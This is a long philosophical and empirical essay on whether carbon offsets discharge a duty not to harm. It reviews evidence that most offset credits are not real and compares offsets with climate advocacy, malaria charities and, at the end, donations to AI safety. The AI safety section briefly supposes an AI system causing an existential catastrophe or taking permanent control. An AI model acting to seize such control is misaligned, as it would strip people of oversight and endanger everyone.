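Lawford-Smith agrees that emissions do unjust harm but denies that everyone in a rich country must offset them. Ordinary life involves people in many other injustices. A phone may contain minerals from mines that finance a war, a shirt may come from a sweatshop, and buying petrol may enrich a dictator. Someone might have to give up her job and friends and grow her own food in the country to avoid all of this, which would be an unreasonable moral demand.

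Lawford-Smith concludes that nobody in this position has a duty to do no injustice, because a duty has to be feasible. Justice can require at most that they minimise injustice, up to the point where the demands become too great. Offsetting is then a pro tanto duty, which carries some weight but gives way to weightier duties. She also doubts that anyone can rank harms to factory workers, farm animals and future generations on a single scale. If nobody can, a person may choose which injustices to withdraw from, and someone who works hard against sweatshops might do enough without buying offsets.

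Broome's best answer is that offsetting is cheap. It costs a few hundred dollars a year, so it hardly competes with buying fewer clothes or keeping an old phone, and few other injustices can be remedied for so little money. A well-off person can offset her emissions and do these other things too, so her other duties don't excuse her from offsetting.

That answer works only while offsets are cheap. Baras puts an average American's emissions at more than 14 tonnes of CO2 a year, which would cost about $210 to offset at the prices he cites. At Lufthansa's price for immediate reductions, 14 tonnes would cost nearly €11,000. Someone with that much to spend each year could instead do a great deal about other injustices, so they would have to answer Lawford-Smith's question of which should come first.

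## What evaluations of offset projects find

Broome's argument applies only to offsets that work. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of CO2-equivalent removed from the air or kept out of it. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined the most rigorous evaluations and estimated that fewer than one credit in six actually represents a tonne removed or avoided.

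### How a project earns credits

Nobody can measure a tonne that was never emitted. A project's developer therefore begins with a baseline, a forecast of what emissions would be without the project. Once the project is running, the developer measures or estimates its actual emissions and an auditor checks the figures. A registry such as Verra or Gold Standard then issues credits for the difference:

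credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes somewhere else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer forecasts that 500 hectares of forest will be lost in a year, and satellites later show a loss of 300. If each hectare holds 400 tonnes of CO2, the 200-hectare difference earns 80,000 credits.

These credits can fail in four ways. If a new logging ban would have limited the loss to 300 hectares anyway, the project lacks additionality and none of the credits is real. If loggers would have cleared 350 hectares without the project, the baseline was too high and only a quarter are real. If the loggers move to the next valley and clear 100 hectares there, half of the saving is lost. If the saved trees burn ten years later, their carbon returns to the air. Registries insure against fires by holding back some of each forest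 project's credits in a shared buffer pool.

Developers earn more when the baseline is higher, and they hire the auditors themselves. Buyers can't inspect the emissions a developer claims to have prevented, so they can't easily notice an exaggeration.

### Projects that would have happened anyway

The largest offset programme has been the Clean Development Mechanism, which the United Nations ran under the Kyoto Protocol. Companies in rich countries could exceed their emission limits by buying credits from projects in poorer countries. To qualify, the developer of a wind farm had to show that the expected return would justify building it only with income from credits. Officials had no reliable way to check these calculations.

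Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, tested additionality in India without access to financial accounts. For each wind farm with credits, they looked for one without credits that investors had built in the same state and year despite its being smaller, less windy and further from the grid. If the worse farm was worth building without credits, the better one very probably was too.

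For example, developers built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with offset credits at Jangi in Gujarat in 2011. The same year, investors completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm without credits ten miles away. The smaller farm had weaker winds, so it produced about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity, and it was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Of the 472 wind farms with credits, 265 failed the test, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The true share of wasted credits could be higher, because a farm fails only if someone built a worse one nearby. Choosing farms by lottery would have given fewer credits to farms that failed.

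Developers who received credits might have faced obstacles that this comparison misses, such as difficulty borrowing money. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues lowered those farms' estimated output and raised their connection costs, each by up to 20%, and got similar results. The remaining farms could make up for the wasted credits only if each of their credits represented 2.12 tonnes. The journal version, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), keeps the estimate of at least 52%.

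The evidence on wind farms in China is similar. Probst and colleagues describe a study that compared 1,494 wind farms that received credits with others that didn't, and found no sign that the credited farms were less profitable. Credit income is usually small compared with electricity sales, so it seldom determines whether a wind farm gets built.

### Baselines that are too high

Projects that protect tropical forests usually forecast future clearing from past clearing and typically fix that baseline for ten years. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) compared these forecasts with actual clearing in similar places. For each site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas whose earlier clearing matched the site's, and tracked clearing in both after the project began.

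The preprint of *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* examined 27 projects in six countries, covering 31 sites, but dropped five sites that matched their synthetic controls poorly. Only six of the other 26 sites, mostly in Peru, showed some evidence of reduced clearing. The projects that published enough data expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Compared with the synthetic controls, 5.5 million of these credits (6.2%) represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version reaches the same conclusion as the preprint.

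Most sites showed no statistically significant effect, but those projects may still have had some effect. At the African sites, for instance, clearing was on average 412 hectares a year lower than in the controls, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the reduction is small compared with the 2,700 hectares of yearly clearing that the average baseline there predicted.

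A second team, led by Guizar-Coutiño, compared small plots of forest instead of whole sites and found that projects halved the rate of clearing, from 0.4% to 0.2% a year. Probst and colleagues calculate that 42% of the credits in that team's sample were real. For the 26 projects that both teams studied, the estimated shares are much closer, at 10.5% from West's team and 18.5% from Guizar-Coutiño's. But the two teams often disagree about which projects worked (the correlation is only 0.4), so a buyer may choose a project that one team rated highly and the other rated nearly worthless.

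Forest owners in the United States can earn credits without changing how they manage their forests. California's rules often set the baseline at the regional average of carbon per hectare for that type of forest. Owners who have been cutting less than average for decades start above the baseline, so they have the most to gain from joining. An evaluation of 90 such projects found no significant overall change in forest management during the first five years.

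A developer can also raise the baseline by polluting more. Some chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and SF6, two extremely strong greenhouse gases they produced as waste. These projects were probably additional, because destroying such gases is unprofitable unless someone pays for it. But once it became profitable, plants made more of the gases. At two Russian SF6 projects, waste gas rose to as much as 85 times the level the IPCC treats as normal.

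### Stoves that people use less than reported

Stove projects like the one on Elson's flight calculator earn credits for the wood or charcoal that households no longer burn. The developer multiplies the amount of fuel saved by the emissions per unit of fuel, excluding wood that would have grown back. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the results of 51 projects in 25 countries, replacing the developers' doubtful inputs with values from published research. The projects had received 26.7 million credits for reductions of about 2.9 million tonnes, or 9.2 credits per real tonne (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

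Developers reported that 86% of the stoves they distributed were in use, compared with 58% in independent studies. They also reported that households with a new stove cooked 98% of their meals on it, compared with 52% in the independent studies. Under one common method, someone hired by the project asks whether the household has used the stove in the last week or month. People tend to give the answer they think the visitor wants, and a yes can count as full use for a year or two.

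The largest error was in the share of wood that came from forests that weren't growing back. On average, developers assumed a share three times as high as published estimates suggest. But several methods underestimated the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of fuel, and correcting that alone would have given the projects more credits.

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues didn't observe these particular kitchens, which weakens their analysis. They assumed that people used the stoves about as much as people in similar projects elsewhere. An experiment in India supports their analysis, though it was small. Researchers gave a stove approved for credits to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant reduction in firewood use. Two fifths of the households with a new stove kept using the old one.

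Projects that meter fuel or track fuel sales did far better, issuing about 1.5 credits for each tonne of emissions they actually avoided. That estimate comes from only three projects, all using wood pellets, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4.

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the market to fund only the cleanest stoves, which run on gas, electricity, ethanol or certain pellets. Roth, Masera and other practitioners replied in an opinion article, *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*. They welcome the scrutiny but want clean cooking to be available to everyone. Many poor families can't afford to keep buying fuel, which is a good reason to keep subsidising better wood stoves. But that doesn't justify counting those stoves as cancelling a flight, and a donor can pay for them without claiming any emissions reductions.

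### Leakage, fire and double counting

Much less is known about leakage, the emissions that projects push elsewhere. Most of the evaluations, including the recalculation for stoves, leave it out. If it occurs, the true success rates are even lower than the estimates.

Evidence on reversal, the later release of stored carbon, is also limited. Probst and colleagues cite a review of 57 forestry projects whose developers had understated this risk. The projects received, on average, 26.5% more credits than a proper allowance for the risk would have permitted. Stove projects face the same risk, but no registry holds back credits for it.

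More than half of stove projects operate in areas where a forest project is also earning credits for reduced clearing, so two projects may claim credit for the same tree.

### The overall share of real credits

Probst and colleagues found 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared project results with a credible alternative, such as similar land without a project. They divided the emission reductions each project probably achieved by the credits it received, then averaged these ratios, giving more weight to projects with more credits.

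| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | no measurable reduction | The farms were viable without credits |
| Forest management in the United States | no measurable reduction | Owners were already cutting less than average |
| Cooking stoves | 11% | Developers overstated use and fuel savings |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Plants produced more waste gas |
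| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted too much clearing |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants produced more waste gas |

These projects received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and about 812 million of them probably represent no real reduction.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Probst and colleagues count a reduction as zero if it isn't statistically significant, which ignores any small real effect of wind farms and forest management. They also leave out reversal, double counting and most leakage. Including these would lower the share of real credits. They call the 812 million a lower bound because many credits from types of project outside their analysis may not be real either. Their average describes past credits of the types that researchers have evaluated, so it is only a rough guide to a new credit, such as one from a landfill.

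Verra and Gold Standard now exclude wind farms in most countries, although a newer registry, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them. West and colleagues recommend updating forest baselines with data from comparison areas, and Verra has considered doing so. New markets may have the same problems as older ones, since VoxDev reports that the Paris Agreement's trading rules and new schemes in China and India all allow offsets on terms similar to those of the Clean Development Mechanism.

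Malte Toetzke, who worked on the 2024 assessment, still defends credits for projects that can't easily get funding elsewhere. He told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that limiting the market to such projects would raise prices and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. That seems right, but this limit would also remove the cheap credits that Broome's argument depends on.

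### How much damage late removal undoes

Removing CO2 does less good the later it happens. In a 2023 working paper, Burke and colleagues considered a hypothetical technology that permanently removes a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020. Removing the tonne immediately would prevent all the damage it would do by 2100. Removing it after ten years would prevent about 80% of that damage, and after 25 years about 50%. According to Stanford, the version published in 2026 has the same result for a 25-year delay.

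Delay matters much less if the harm is spread evenly over 170 years, as in the earlier estimate based on Broome's figures. Only 15% of the harm would then occur before the gas is removed, even after a 25-year wait. The results differ partly because Burke and colleagues stop counting in 2100, so 25 years is nearly a third of their period. They also assume that economies never recover growth lost to heat, so removing the gas stops an economy from falling further behind but doesn't restore what it has already lost. If economies do recover, late removal prevents more of the damage.

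By their figures, someone who pays for removal ten years late needs to remove 1.25 tonnes for every tonne emitted to balance the total damage, and two tonnes after 25 years.

### The cost of cancelling a lifetime's emissions

Credits are cheap because so many of them offset little or nothing. West and colleagues cite sales of 227.7 million forest and land-use credits in 2021 for $1.3 billion, or about $5.70 per credit. Baras's figures for offsetting an average American's emissions imply about $15 per credit. In 2024, the prices in Elson's calculator were about £7 a tonne for stoves and £28 a tonne for British trees.

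Durable removal, which takes CO2 from the air and stores it for many centuries, costs far more than most credits. The table uses Bressler's lifetime total of 1,276 tonnes for an average American, assumes a price of $500 a tonne only for illustration, and ignores delay. Each $100 change in the price per tonne changes the lifetime cost by about $128,000.

| Purchase | Price per credit | Credits per tonne emitted | Lifetime cost |
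|---|---|---|---|
| Forest credits, advertised price | $5.70 | 1 | $7,300 |
| Forest credits, if 25% are real | $5.70 | 4 | $29,000 |
| Typical credits, advertised price | $15 | 1 | $19,000 |
| Typical credits, if 16% are real | $15 | 6.25 | $120,000 |
| Durable removal, assumed price | $500 | 1 | $638,000 |

Spread over eighty years, typical credits cost about $240 a year at the advertised price, close to the few hundred dollars Broome has in mind. Allowing for failures raises the cost to $1,500 a year, and durable removal would cost $8,000 a year at the assumed price. Many well-off people could afford $1,500, but it is harder to say that everybody in a rich country can easily reduce their emissions to zero.

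Credits may still be good value at the corrected price. At $15 a credit and a 16% success rate, preventing a tonne of emissions costs $94, less than half of the $237 in damage that Bressler calculates using the EPA's method. This comparison holds only if buying 6.25 credits really does prevent a tonne.

### Buying several credits for each tonne

If each credit independently had a 16% chance of being real, buying extra would work well. The average American would need about 7,975 credits to cancel 1,276 tonnes, and the number of real credits would almost always be within about 5% of that number of tonnes.

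In practice, credits fail together, because every credit from a forest project depends on the same baseline and many stove projects use the same flawed surveys. In the extreme case, all 7,975 credits come from one project and are either all real or all worthless. The buyer then has an 84% chance of cancelling nothing and a 16% chance of cancelling more than six times her emissions. Spreading the money over many projects reduces this risk, but less so if they all use the same method.

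With or without this correlation, she expects to cancel 1,276 tonnes. Because harm is roughly proportional to emissions over such small amounts, she adds about zero expected harm. That satisfies the weaker version of Broome's claim, but it isn't enough on Buchak's view that fairness gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Someone who accepts that view should use several unrelated methods of offsetting and buy a larger safety margin.

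A more serious problem is that the 16% is an average, which doesn't measure what one buyer's purchase changes. As of November 2021, the forest projects that West and colleagues examined had issued about 47 million credits that were still unused. Buying one can't save trees in a year that has already passed. At best, it raises demand and encourages developers to protect more forest later.

Extra demand may also attract projects that would have happened anyway. A developer who was already going to build a wind farm can sell credits for little more than the cost of the paperwork, while one who has to change something needs a higher price. The cheapest new credits may therefore be less likely than past ones to represent real reductions. If none of them do, buying six instead of one still cancels nothing.

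Buyers can avoid much of this by choosing projects that would not happen without their money and that measure their results. Metered stoves meet the second condition much better than other stoves, but whether they meet the first is largely untested. Durable removal does better on the first, because hardly anyone would take CO2 out of the air and bury it without being paid.

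## Giving to climate advocacy and malaria charities instead of offsetting

Broome himself thinks that money spent on offsets would do much more good elsewhere. In his 2023 essay, he compares two ways of spending $10. It can offset one tonne of emissions, which gives other people about four hours of life. Alternatively, it can go to a charity that saves lives. GiveWell, a non-profit that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, estimates that several charities, including some that protect people from malaria, save a life for $5,000 or less. Broome assumes that someone saved from malaria lives another 30 years, or 262,800 hours. At $5,000 a life, $10 buys 526 of those hours, about 130 times as much life as the offset.

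Stefánsson makes the comparison for a whole lifetime. At the philosopher William MacAskill's price of $5 a tonne, offsetting an average American's 1,200 tonnes costs $6,000. Offsetting them gives other people between half a year and seven years of life in total. At GiveWell's 2021 estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per life, the same $6,000 saves an average of 1.2 to 2 children, who each gain more than 57 years, for a total of at least 68 to 114 years.

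MacAskill's figure of $5 a tonne included a margin for error. The best guess for Cool Earth, the charity he chose, was $1.34. Stefánsson is right that his conclusion would hold even at that price. The $6,000 would then offset about 4,500 tonnes and give other people at most 26 years of life.

### The comparison with higher death rates

The gap narrows if a tonne of CO2 causes more deaths than Broome's four-hour estimate implies. The table shows the cost of preventing one expected death by offsetting, first at Broome's $10 a tonne and then at $94, which is the cost of actually offsetting a tonne if credits cost $15 and only 16% of them work.

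| Estimate | Tonnes of CO2 per death | Cost per death at $10 a tonne | Cost per death at $94 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler 2025, rising incomes protect people | 7,309 | $73,000 | $687,000 |
| Bressler 2025, vulnerability stays the same | 2,542 | $25,000 | $239,000 |
| Upper end of Pearce's range | 367 | $3,700 | $34,000 |

Preventing a death through offsets costs about $25,000, five times GiveWell's $5,000 figure for malaria charities, even at the higher of Bressler's two death rates and with offsets that always work. The malaria figures are a few years old, but the cost of saving a life would have to rise fivefold before the two options were equal. Offsets match malaria charities only at the upper end of Pearce's range, which is not based on data, and only if every credit is real.

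Counting years of life widens the gap again, because malaria mostly kills young children and heat mostly kills old people. If each heat death shortens a life by ten years, the higher of Bressler's rates gives 34 hours of life for $10, about a fifteenth of what the malaria charity achieves.

These figures make it harder to accept Broome's view that an emitter should offset before she gives to better causes. An average American who allows for failed credits would spend about $120,000 over her life to cancel emissions that cause 0.17 expected deaths. The same money would save 24 children from malaria. Broome would answer, as in the surgeon case, that she may not harm some people in order to help others. That answer is less convincing here, because she would fail to save about 140 children for every death she avoids causing. The conflict between offsetting and saving children would nearly disappear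 if she could prevent the same amount of emissions for a few hundred dollars.

Broome thinks governments should not neglect the climate, even though malaria charities are cheaper. He estimates that eradicating malaria would take a few hundred billion dollars, while dealing with climate change would take tens of trillions. A government that kept spending on malaria would get less and less for each extra dollar, until cutting emissions became the better use of its money. He adds that citizens are responsible for getting their government to act, through voting and activism. A donor can also pay other people to campaign, which might prevent far more emissions per dollar than an offset.

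### How a small donation could prevent many tonnes

A successful campaign can redirect public money worth many times its own budget. Johannes Ackva manages the climate fund at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. He estimates that philanthropy makes up about 0.5% of all climate spending. In a press quotation reprinted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, he advises donors to look for organisations that make use of the much larger sums of public money.

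The expected cost of preventing a tonne this way is

cost per tonne = C / (T × p × s)

where C is the donation, T is the number of tonnes the policy would prevent, p is the chance that the policy succeeds, and s is the share of that chance due to the donation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million donation raises a law's chance of passing from 27% to 30%, and that the law would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions. The donation then prevents an expected 3 million tonnes, at about 33 cents per tonne. But there is a 97% chance that it makes no difference, because the law would pass without it or fail even with it.

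The last two factors are very hard to estimate. Nobody can observe how a vote in Congress would have gone without one of the campaigners. Evaluators may also use a charity's whole budget over several years as C. This gives the average effect per dollar, but a new donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar, which may be smaller.

### Estimates for the Clean Air Task Force

The best-known estimate of this type dates from 2018, when Founders Pledge recommended the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that campaigns for cleaner energy technology and policy. Clean Air Task Force's *Rated Top Climate Charity by Founders Pledge* puts the estimate at $0.10 to $1 per tonne of CO2-equivalent. According to *Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective*, the central estimate for the group's future work was 3.41 tonnes per dollar, with a range of 0.182 to 31.4. This is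 equivalent to 29 cents per tonne, with a range of 3 cents to $5.50.

An online discussion, *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions*, combines these prices with Bressler's 2021 death rate. Preventing one death costs $1,286 at the central price, $133 at the lowest and $24,387 at the highest. At Bressler's main 2025 rate, the central figure rises to about $2,100, still less than GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving someone from malaria.

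The result can differ when the comparison uses hours of life. The table shows how many hours $10 buys under three estimates of the harm per tonne. Bressler's columns are based on the assumption that each heat death shortens a life by ten years.

| Use of $10 | Broome, 4 hours per tonne | Bressler's main estimate, 12 hours | Bressler, vulnerability stays the same, 34 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets at $10 a tonne | 4 | 12 | 34 |
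| Advocacy, highest price | 7 | 22 | 62 |
| Advocacy, central price | 140 | 410 | 1,200 |
| Advocacy, lowest price | 1,300 | 3,800 | 10,700 |
| Malaria charity | 526 | 526 | 526 |

Using Broome's estimate of four hours of life lost per tonne, the malaria charity gives people nearly four times as much life as advocacy at its central price. With the highest harm per tonne in the table, advocacy gives more than twice as much as the malaria charity. A donor would need to know the harm per tonne much more precisely to choose between them on this basis. The price of advocacy also varies by a factor of about 170.

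Founders Pledge also estimated the effect of the Clean Air Task Force's 2018 campaign to expand 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing CO2 and storing it underground. *Climate recommendations in EA*, an online discussion of climate charities, gives the estimated cost as $0.11 a tonne, compared with roughly $0.30 for the Task Force's American work as a whole. Giving Green, another organisation that recommends climate charities, also endorsed the Task Force, and cited both of Founders Pledge's figures while preparing its own estimate.

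Founders Pledge based its 45Q model on the Clean Air Task Force's own study of carbon capture at power plants, which assumed that plants would capture 80% of their CO2. Founders Pledge put a 50% chance on the credit having no effect. It also assumed that the cost of capture falls 10% each time total capacity doubles, so five doublings would cut the cost by about 41%. The model included the additional CO2 that other countries would capture because of the lower cost.

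A critic in the discussion objected that the tax credit might increase emissions, a possibility the model didn't include. A coal plant that captures 80% of its CO2 still emits the rest, while a wind farm emits almost none. The critic cited a North Dakota coal plant that was going to close and be replaced by wind power. A new developer planned to keep it running and called the capture credits essential. The critic calculated that at $85 a tonne, the credit is worth nearly 7 cents for every kilowatt-hour a coal plant generates. Coal companies were also lobbying for the credit, so it might have passed without help from an environmental group.

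Defenders of the credit replied that it was unlikely to keep many coal plants open. They wanted to develop carbon capture for cement and chemical works, whose emissions are harder to cut. Founders Pledge added that support from a credible environmental group can stop politicians from dismissing the credit as a favour to the fossil fuel industry. One defender accepted that the range of possible results should be very wide and probably include negative ones.

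The critic is right about the model's structure. Assigning a 50% chance of no effect lowers the average but can never make it negative. If the policy might do harm, an evaluator has to estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do.

In the same discussion, Founders Pledge described analyses like this one as "clearly wrong" and said that none of its grants depended on it. It said the main purpose of such analyses is to explain how a campaign could work. Ackva thinks the 2018 analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions", according to *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*. The organisation now relies more on features that it expects to make a grant effective. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* calls these "impact multipliers", which include neglectedness, advocacy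 and policy additionality.

Comparing the estimates with the world's emissions rules out some of the most optimistic figures. One calculation in the post on the fund's long-term effects comes to roughly 2,000 tonnes per dollar. At that rate, the $38.8 million the fund granted in 2025 would prevent about 78 billion tonnes, or nearly two years of the world's CO2 emissions, which is not believable. At the 2018 central estimate, the same grants would prevent about 130 million tonnes, a little more than one day's emissions. That is possible, but this comparison doesn't show that it is true.

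Founders Pledge argues that uncertainty alone doesn't make a donation less valuable, since an ambitious policy can have extremely large benefits. That is correct if the donation's average effect is known, but here the average is also in doubt. Evaluators who search for the most cost-effective charity will also tend to pick one whose effect they have overestimated.

### What happened to the Inflation Reduction Act

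The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy and electric cars, was the kind of victory that climate advocates hope to win. In January 2025 Bressler estimated that it would save 2.8 million lives. He used a published projection that the act would avoid 188 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025, rising to about a billion tonnes a year in 2040, for a total of 22 billion tonnes by 2050. He then multiplied each year's tonnes by the expected deaths per tonne.

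If people stay as vulnerable to heat as they are now, the estimate rises to 8.6 million lives. Counting only the first hundred years after each reduction gives about 1.4 million lives. Bressler left out the lives that cleaner air would save. He valued the climate benefits at $4.7 trillion using the EPA's method and at $74 trillion with income weighting.

If a $10 million campaign had raised the chance of passing such a law by just one percentage point, it would have prevented an expected 220 million tonnes of emissions, at less than 5 cents per tonne. It would also have saved an expected 28,000 lives, at about $360 per life.

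In July 2025, six months after Bressler's paper, Congress repealed much of the law through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The act ends tax credits and grant programmes years ahead of schedule, according to the University of Maryland's *A Review of Federal Climate Policy Rollbacks in the United States* (2025). It also ends subsidies for electric vehicles (Resources for the Future). Wind and solar projects can get the full credits only if construction starts within about a year (Founders Pledge, *What Does the One Big Beautiful Bill Really Mean for the Climate?*). Congress kept support for geothermal energy, advanced nuclear power and energy storage. It also kept the Loan Programs Office, which lends to companies building the first commercial plants of a new type.

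Evolved Energy Research's *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill on the U.S. Energy Transition* estimates that the bill will add 190 million tonnes of emissions in 2030 and 470 million in 2035. The 2035 figure is about 7% of national emissions, according to C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025). Founders Pledge gives a cumulative total of about 2 billion tonnes by 2035. These figures exclude the effect of Donald Trump's executive actions. The REPEAT Project (2025), which produced the model, treats the repeal of emission rules, fuel economy standards and appliance efficiency rules as a separate scenario.

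At Bressler's main rate of deaths per tonne, 2 billion extra tonnes cause about 270,000 deaths. ProPublica, citing a working paper by Bressler, reports that at most 1% of the deaths from the additional American emissions will occur in the United States.

The loss of 270,000 lives is less than a tenth of Bressler's 2.8 million, but two thirds of his total depended on emissions avoided after 2035. In 2035, the repeal adds back half of the 937 million tonnes he expected the law to avoid that year. If half of the later reductions also disappear, his estimate falls to about 1.6 million lives. This figure is rough because it combines two models with different baselines and leaves out the executive actions.

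The original projection may already have been too high. R Street Institute's *The Abatement Costs of the IRA Energy Subsidies Are Rising* finds that clean energy grew more slowly under the law than analysts had expected. It estimates that the law cost $600 for each tonne of CO2 it prevented, or $208 for its electricity subsidies alone. Estimates of leverage usually leave this cost out. A donor can prevent a tonne for a few cents only because taxpayers and companies pay the rest, and the government might otherwise have used the taxpayers' money to save lives.

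Founders Pledge did not give a new cost per tonne in its analysis of the repeal, but it argued that the long-term damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The United States will lose 140 gigawatts of solar power by 2035, which is less than 2% of forecast world capacity and should hardly affect the price of solar panels elsewhere. Geothermal power is at a much earlier stage, and the surviving credits should add 10 gigawatts of it. Founders Pledge expects the newer technologies that kept their support, including geothermal and advanced nuclear power, to prevent well over 2 billion tonnes of emissions in total, mostly after 2035.

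In *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act*, Hart, an energy policy researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the new act could do more for clean energy worldwide than the law it replaced. He points to the geothermal company Fervo, which raised billions of dollars in May 2026 and seems to be preparing to build 80 to 100 power plants. That is encouraging, but the plants have yet to make geothermal power cheap in the countries where most future emissions will occur. The 45Q estimate also depended on early subsidies bringing costs down around the world.

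The repeal changed how Founders Pledge spends its money. Its 2025 impact report lists policy reversal among the risks that could keep a donation from achieving its intended results. To account for this risk, the formula needs another factor for the share of the tonnes that would still be avoided after later policy changes. For example, if a law has an even chance of being repealed after delivering half its emissions cuts, the tonnes it is expected to avoid fall by a quarter.

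In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $22.8 million to build support for clean energy among American conservatives, and it expanded its grants in Europe and Asia. It gave another $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups that defended the Loan Programs Office. Congress kept the office, and Founders Pledge counts this as a success for the grant. But Trump's energy secretary had also praised the office, so the grant could deserve much of the credit or almost none.

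### Whether an expected reduction counts as an offset

Broome explains that a utilitarian has no special duty to cancel her own emissions and should give where the money does the most good. The problem arises for someone who accepts a separate duty not to harm and wants to meet it cheaply by donating to climate advocacy.

At 29 cents a tonne, cancelling an average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes would cost $370. At the pessimistic estimate of $5.50 a tonne, it would cost about $7,000, roughly as much as forest credits at their advertised price. These figures are averages, and a single donation might have no effect. If a $370 donation had a one in a million chance of deciding whether a law passes that would prevent 1.276 billion tonnes, it would prevent 1,276 tonnes on average but would almost certainly prevent none.

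There is a good case that her donation is enough to meet the duty. If the duty forbids her to raise anyone's risk, we should look at the combined effect of her emissions and her donation on each possible victim. Her emissions raise each person's risk of death by about 1 in 50 billion. The law would lower that risk by a million times as much, and her donation has a one in a million chance of bringing it about. The two effects cancel out for everyone, apart from differences in timing. Ordinary credits are also a gamble, since someone who buys all of hers from one project may have an 84% chance of cancelling nothing. It is hard to say how small a chance of success is too small to meet the duty.

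The case against starts from Stefánsson's definition of offsetting as paying someone to ensure that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air stays as it would have been without the emission. A donation with only a small chance of preventing emissions doesn't ensure this, just as a lottery ticket doesn't settle a $370 debt even if the average prize is $370.

The comparison with a debt is imperfect, because a creditor is owed a definite sum, while the possible victims are owed only protection from added risk. But people may reasonably want more than a donation that cancels the harm on average. On Buchak's view that fairness gives extra weight to bad outcomes, a small chance of doing a lot of good counts for much less. Suppose a chance of p gets a weight of only p², so that a one in a million chance counts for a millionth of its usual value. If the chance rises in proportion to the donation,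 the emitter would have to give a thousand times as much, or $370,000, to make up for the lower weight.

Advocacy also leaves most of the work of cutting emissions to others. Baras argues that paying a polluter to stop counts for less if the polluter already had a duty not to pollute. Governments likewise already have a duty to cut emissions, and taxpayers bear most of the cost when they do.

The first answer seems right in principle, because the duty concerns risk and no offset can guarantee its result. In practice, the emitter has to know that her donation lowers expected emissions by at least as much as she emits. If she is unsure how much it costs to prevent a ton of emissions, she can give more, but this makes things worse if the campaign raises emissions, as critics of 45Q think it might. Advocacy can therefore be a poor way to make sure that she imposes no extra risk, even when it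 is an excellent way to do good with money.

A donation to a malaria charity does not cancel her emissions under either answer. It leaves the gas in the air and mostly saves young children alive today, while about half of the deaths from her emissions will occur after 2125.

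## Estimates of what a donation to AI safety achieves

A donor willing to bet on a small chance of changing a climate law might make a similar bet on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing disasters. Most of the expected benefit comes from preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has happened before, so every estimate starts with someone's judgement of how likely one is.

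### How the estimate works

The calculation resembles the one for climate campaigns:

L = p × f × (d / B) × N

L is the expected number of lives saved, p is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and f is the fraction of that probability that a large budget, B, would remove. d is the amount the donor gives, and N is the number of lives that would be lost in the catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1% and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. The risk then falls from 1% to 0.99%, a cut of 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. If the effect is proportional to the money, and N is the 8.2 billion people alive now, a $5,000 donation gives

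L = 0.01 × 0.01 × (5,000 / 1,000,000,000) × 8.2 billion ≈ 4.1

The donation would save about four lives, compared with one if it went to a malaria charity, using GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life. If $1 billion cuts the risk by only a hundredth as much, the same donation would save 0.04 lives, at a cost of about $122,000 per life. The two causes would save the same number of lives per dollar if $1 billion cut the risk by 0.0024 percentage points.

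Counting years of life instead of lives narrows the gap a little. If the average victim would have lived another 40 years, four lives come to about 160 years, while a child saved from malaria gains 57 or more. The figure of 8.2 billion is also somewhat high, because an existential catastrophe might not kill everyone. An AI system could take permanent control instead. And if the catastrophe comes late in the century, many people alive today will already have died of other causes.

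### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three estimates of how many people that is. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, about how long a typical mammal species lasts. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, could come from giving humanity a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System. The main estimate, 10²⁴, gives more weight to space settlement and to conscious computer programs.

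The table applies these estimates to the invented example.

| Lives counted | Lives saved by $5,000 if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 points | If it cuts the risk by 0.0001 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (alive now) | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10¹⁴ | 50,000 | 500 |
| 10¹⁸ | 500 million | 5 million |
| 10²⁴ | 500 trillion | 5 trillion |

With even the smallest estimate of future lives, the donation does far more good than the malaria charity in both columns.

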